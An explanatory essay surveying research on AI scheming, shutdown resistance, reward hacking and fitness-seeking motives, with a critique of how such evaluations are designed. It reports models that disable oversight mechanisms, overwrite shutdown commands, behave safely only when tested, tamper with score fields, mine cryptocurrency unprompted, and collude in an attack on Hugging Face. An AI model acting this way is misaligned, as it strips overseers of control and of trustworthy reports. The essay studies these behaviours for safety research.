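*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do is central to the paper.

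The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers took this as a new phrase, but they had not calculated how often such combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of Nim's signs. Nim also seemed to produce long strings of signs until he got food or was tickled.

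Summerfield and colleagues recommend comparing striking behaviour with control conditions, stating more ordinary explanations in advance, and avoiding language about mental states that the evidence doesn't support. They don't dismiss the risk of scheming, noting that human writing is full of plots to deceive others and gain power, and that a model could copy and extend these in its own actions.

Their concern about controls applies to tests in which the prompt leaves the model little room to do anything but the alarming behaviour. In one, researchers told each model that nothing mattered except achieving its goal "at all costs". The model then learned that its developers had a different goal and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Some models disabled it. This shows that a model can find the harmful means, but it is little evidence of how often a model would use them under ordinary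 instructions.

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark meant to measure such tendencies across many tasks. The title refers to Bostrom's imagined AI that turns everything into paperclips. The researchers ask whether models trained by reinforcement learning are especially likely to pursue instrumental goals, and describe a model that was supposed to make money but started copying itself.

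In 2026 Jakub Hoscilowicz showed that a short addition to the prompt can greatly change scores on this benchmark. Qwen3-30B displayed instrumental behaviour in about 82% of cases when the addition encouraged it and about 3% when the addition discouraged it. Neither prompt was neutral, so we can't infer the model's usual rate from these figures. A single score therefore describes a model together with its instructions. For safety, the low figure is partly reassuring, since an agent determined to gain power would not normally stop because of one sentence. But a capable agent might learn to hide the tendency when a prompt reveals what the tester is looking for.

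### Finishing the task or avoiding shutdown

The best-known dispute about instructions concerns shutdown tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. In one test, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, models were working through mathematics problems when they were instructed to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models might have been confused about which instruction took priority. One told them to finish the problems, and another told them to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

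Palisade then tried more models and clearer prompts. It reported that several models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism when the instructions explicitly prohibited this. In some conditions they did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate depended on how clear and strong the instruction was, where it appeared, and whether the prompt's wording suggested self-preservation. Ambiguity therefore explains only some of the resistance.

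The ambiguity in the instructions also matters less for instrumental convergence than for obedience. If the instructions were unclear, a model that blocked shutdown to finish its problems may not have been defying anyone, but avoiding shutdown could still have been a means to completing its task. That would be very similar to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged because it can't win more games once it is off.

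An experimenter could tell this motive apart from a desire to survive by announcing the shutdown after the last problem. A model that resists only to finish its work should then comply. In another version, the experimenter could promise that a different model will complete the remaining problems. In earlier tests on small agents, researchers could trace resistance to the learning algorithm. This is harder with a commercial language model because it has gone through several kinds of training, most of which outsiders cannot inspect or repeat.

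### What reinforcement learning adds

Imitation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because rewards also change what language models do. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tests language models in four games with deliberate loopholes, which the prompts did not tell the models to exploit. Reinforcement learning taught the models to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, exaggerate how sure they were of their answers, copy text to raise an automatic score, or alter a score field they could reach.

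These behaviours spread because they earned reward. Sometimes a model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so its usual score did not reveal the exploit. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. In several cases, they were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement than by imitating another model. The researchers had planted the loopholes, so the results show that training can produce such exploits but not how often it does.

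An unplanned case arose while Alibaba researchers were training ROME, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. In a technical report first published at the end of 2025, they confirm that the agent diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency without being prompted to. They call the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, but they also say the task did not require it, and they don't show that mining helped the agent earn reward. The case is good evidence of unprompted resource use but weaker evidence of an instrumental subgoal, which would have to serve some further goal.

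A much larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit particular software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had cooperated, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Some agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the group.

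The evidence on motives comes mainly from the agents' written reasoning. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 expressed interest in the scoring software and 21 in helping other agents or the group. Wijk and colleagues used another AI model to sort these statements and had no time to check the results closely.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, which may have contributed to the attack. Some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began seeking access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others declined to take part. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

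This incident fits Bostrom's argument more closely than most of the game experiments do, because the agents explained in words why more access might help. They had also moved well beyond the software they were supposed to attack. But they were all taking the same test, so the incident does not show that agents with very different goals would do the same.

Self-preservation does not explain well why some agents gave up their runs. Many believed they had little chance of passing, so they had little to lose, but a purely selfish agent would still have had no reason to help. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model. The robots that evolved to share food were also helping their clones, but selection had favoured robots that helped relatives. OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorized cooperation came from training in which agents worked in teams.

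### How selection could become a motive

The agents' interest in the scoring software raises the question of whether a trained model can come to want whatever its training selected for, which selection alone does not settle. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, uses its title term for AI systems that pursue high reward, or being selected and deployed, for its own sake. Redwood presents them as one of several possible results of training.

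Suppose a programming model always passes its tests. Its goal may be to get a high score, to be deployed, or to achieve something long-term that deployment would help with. Or it may have a collection of narrower habits and aims that together produce good programs. If all of these motives lead to the same actions in training, developers cannot tell from the score which ones the model has.

Redwood's proposed "honest test" could distinguish some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting, but would probably not deploy the model if it misused that control.

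| Motive | What the model wants for its own sake | What it should do in an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in the current task | Take the reward |
| Influence-seeking | To be the model that developers deploy | Decline, so that they still deploy it |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that being deployed would serve | Decline, for the same reason |

The predictions depend on the model believing the offer. A reward-seeker that suspected a trick might decline too.

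Redwood Research suggests that training could turn a schemer, which seeks selection as a means to another goal, into an influence-seeker, which seeks selection as a final goal. A schemer has to keep reasoning that selection serves its other goal, but if this step never changes what it does in training, nothing reinforces the step and it may fade. The agent that collected keys after it no longer needed them had similarly come to pursue a means as an end.

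Redwood also thinks fitness-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that applies in every training task. Here Redwood is reasoning about what training might favour rather than reporting what it has produced. Training might instead produce many narrower aims, which would be closer to how the Khepera found its charger. Redwood says fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise, and expects real motives to be mixed. For example, the July agents' interest in the scoring software looks like reward-seeking, but a pure reward-seeker would not have sacrificed its own run to help others.

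If fitness-seekers arise, removing the ones that developers notice could make the problem harder to see. A reward-seeker that accepts the offer in an honest test reveals itself. If developers keep retraining until no model accepts, they may get an aligned model or an influence-seeker that declines in order to be deployed. Ofria's screen had a similar effect in Avida when it deleted the organisms whose improvements showed in the test.

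The claim that a fitness-seeker would try to take power from people needs its own argument, as Thorstad says of claims about catastrophe. According to Redwood, the answer depends partly on how far ahead the system looks. A model that cares only about its reward for building one small program would probably receive it long before it could gain control of anything important. If it treated months of deployment as a single task with one final reward, seizing control during that time could increase the reward. The Khepera's trips to the charger likewise raised its score only because the extra steps counted towards that same score.

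Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), a later analysis of these dangers, describes itself as speculation about the future. To test the simplest part of the theory, researchers could train models on tasks where high reward and the user's wishes usually coincide, then give them tasks unlike any in training where the two differ. A model that followed the reward in many unfamiliar forms would be better evidence of reward-seeking than one that repeated a familiar trick. Researchers would also need to vary the wording and include prompts that never mention rewards or tests, since a model that has read about reward-seeking AI could otherwise be imitating what it read.
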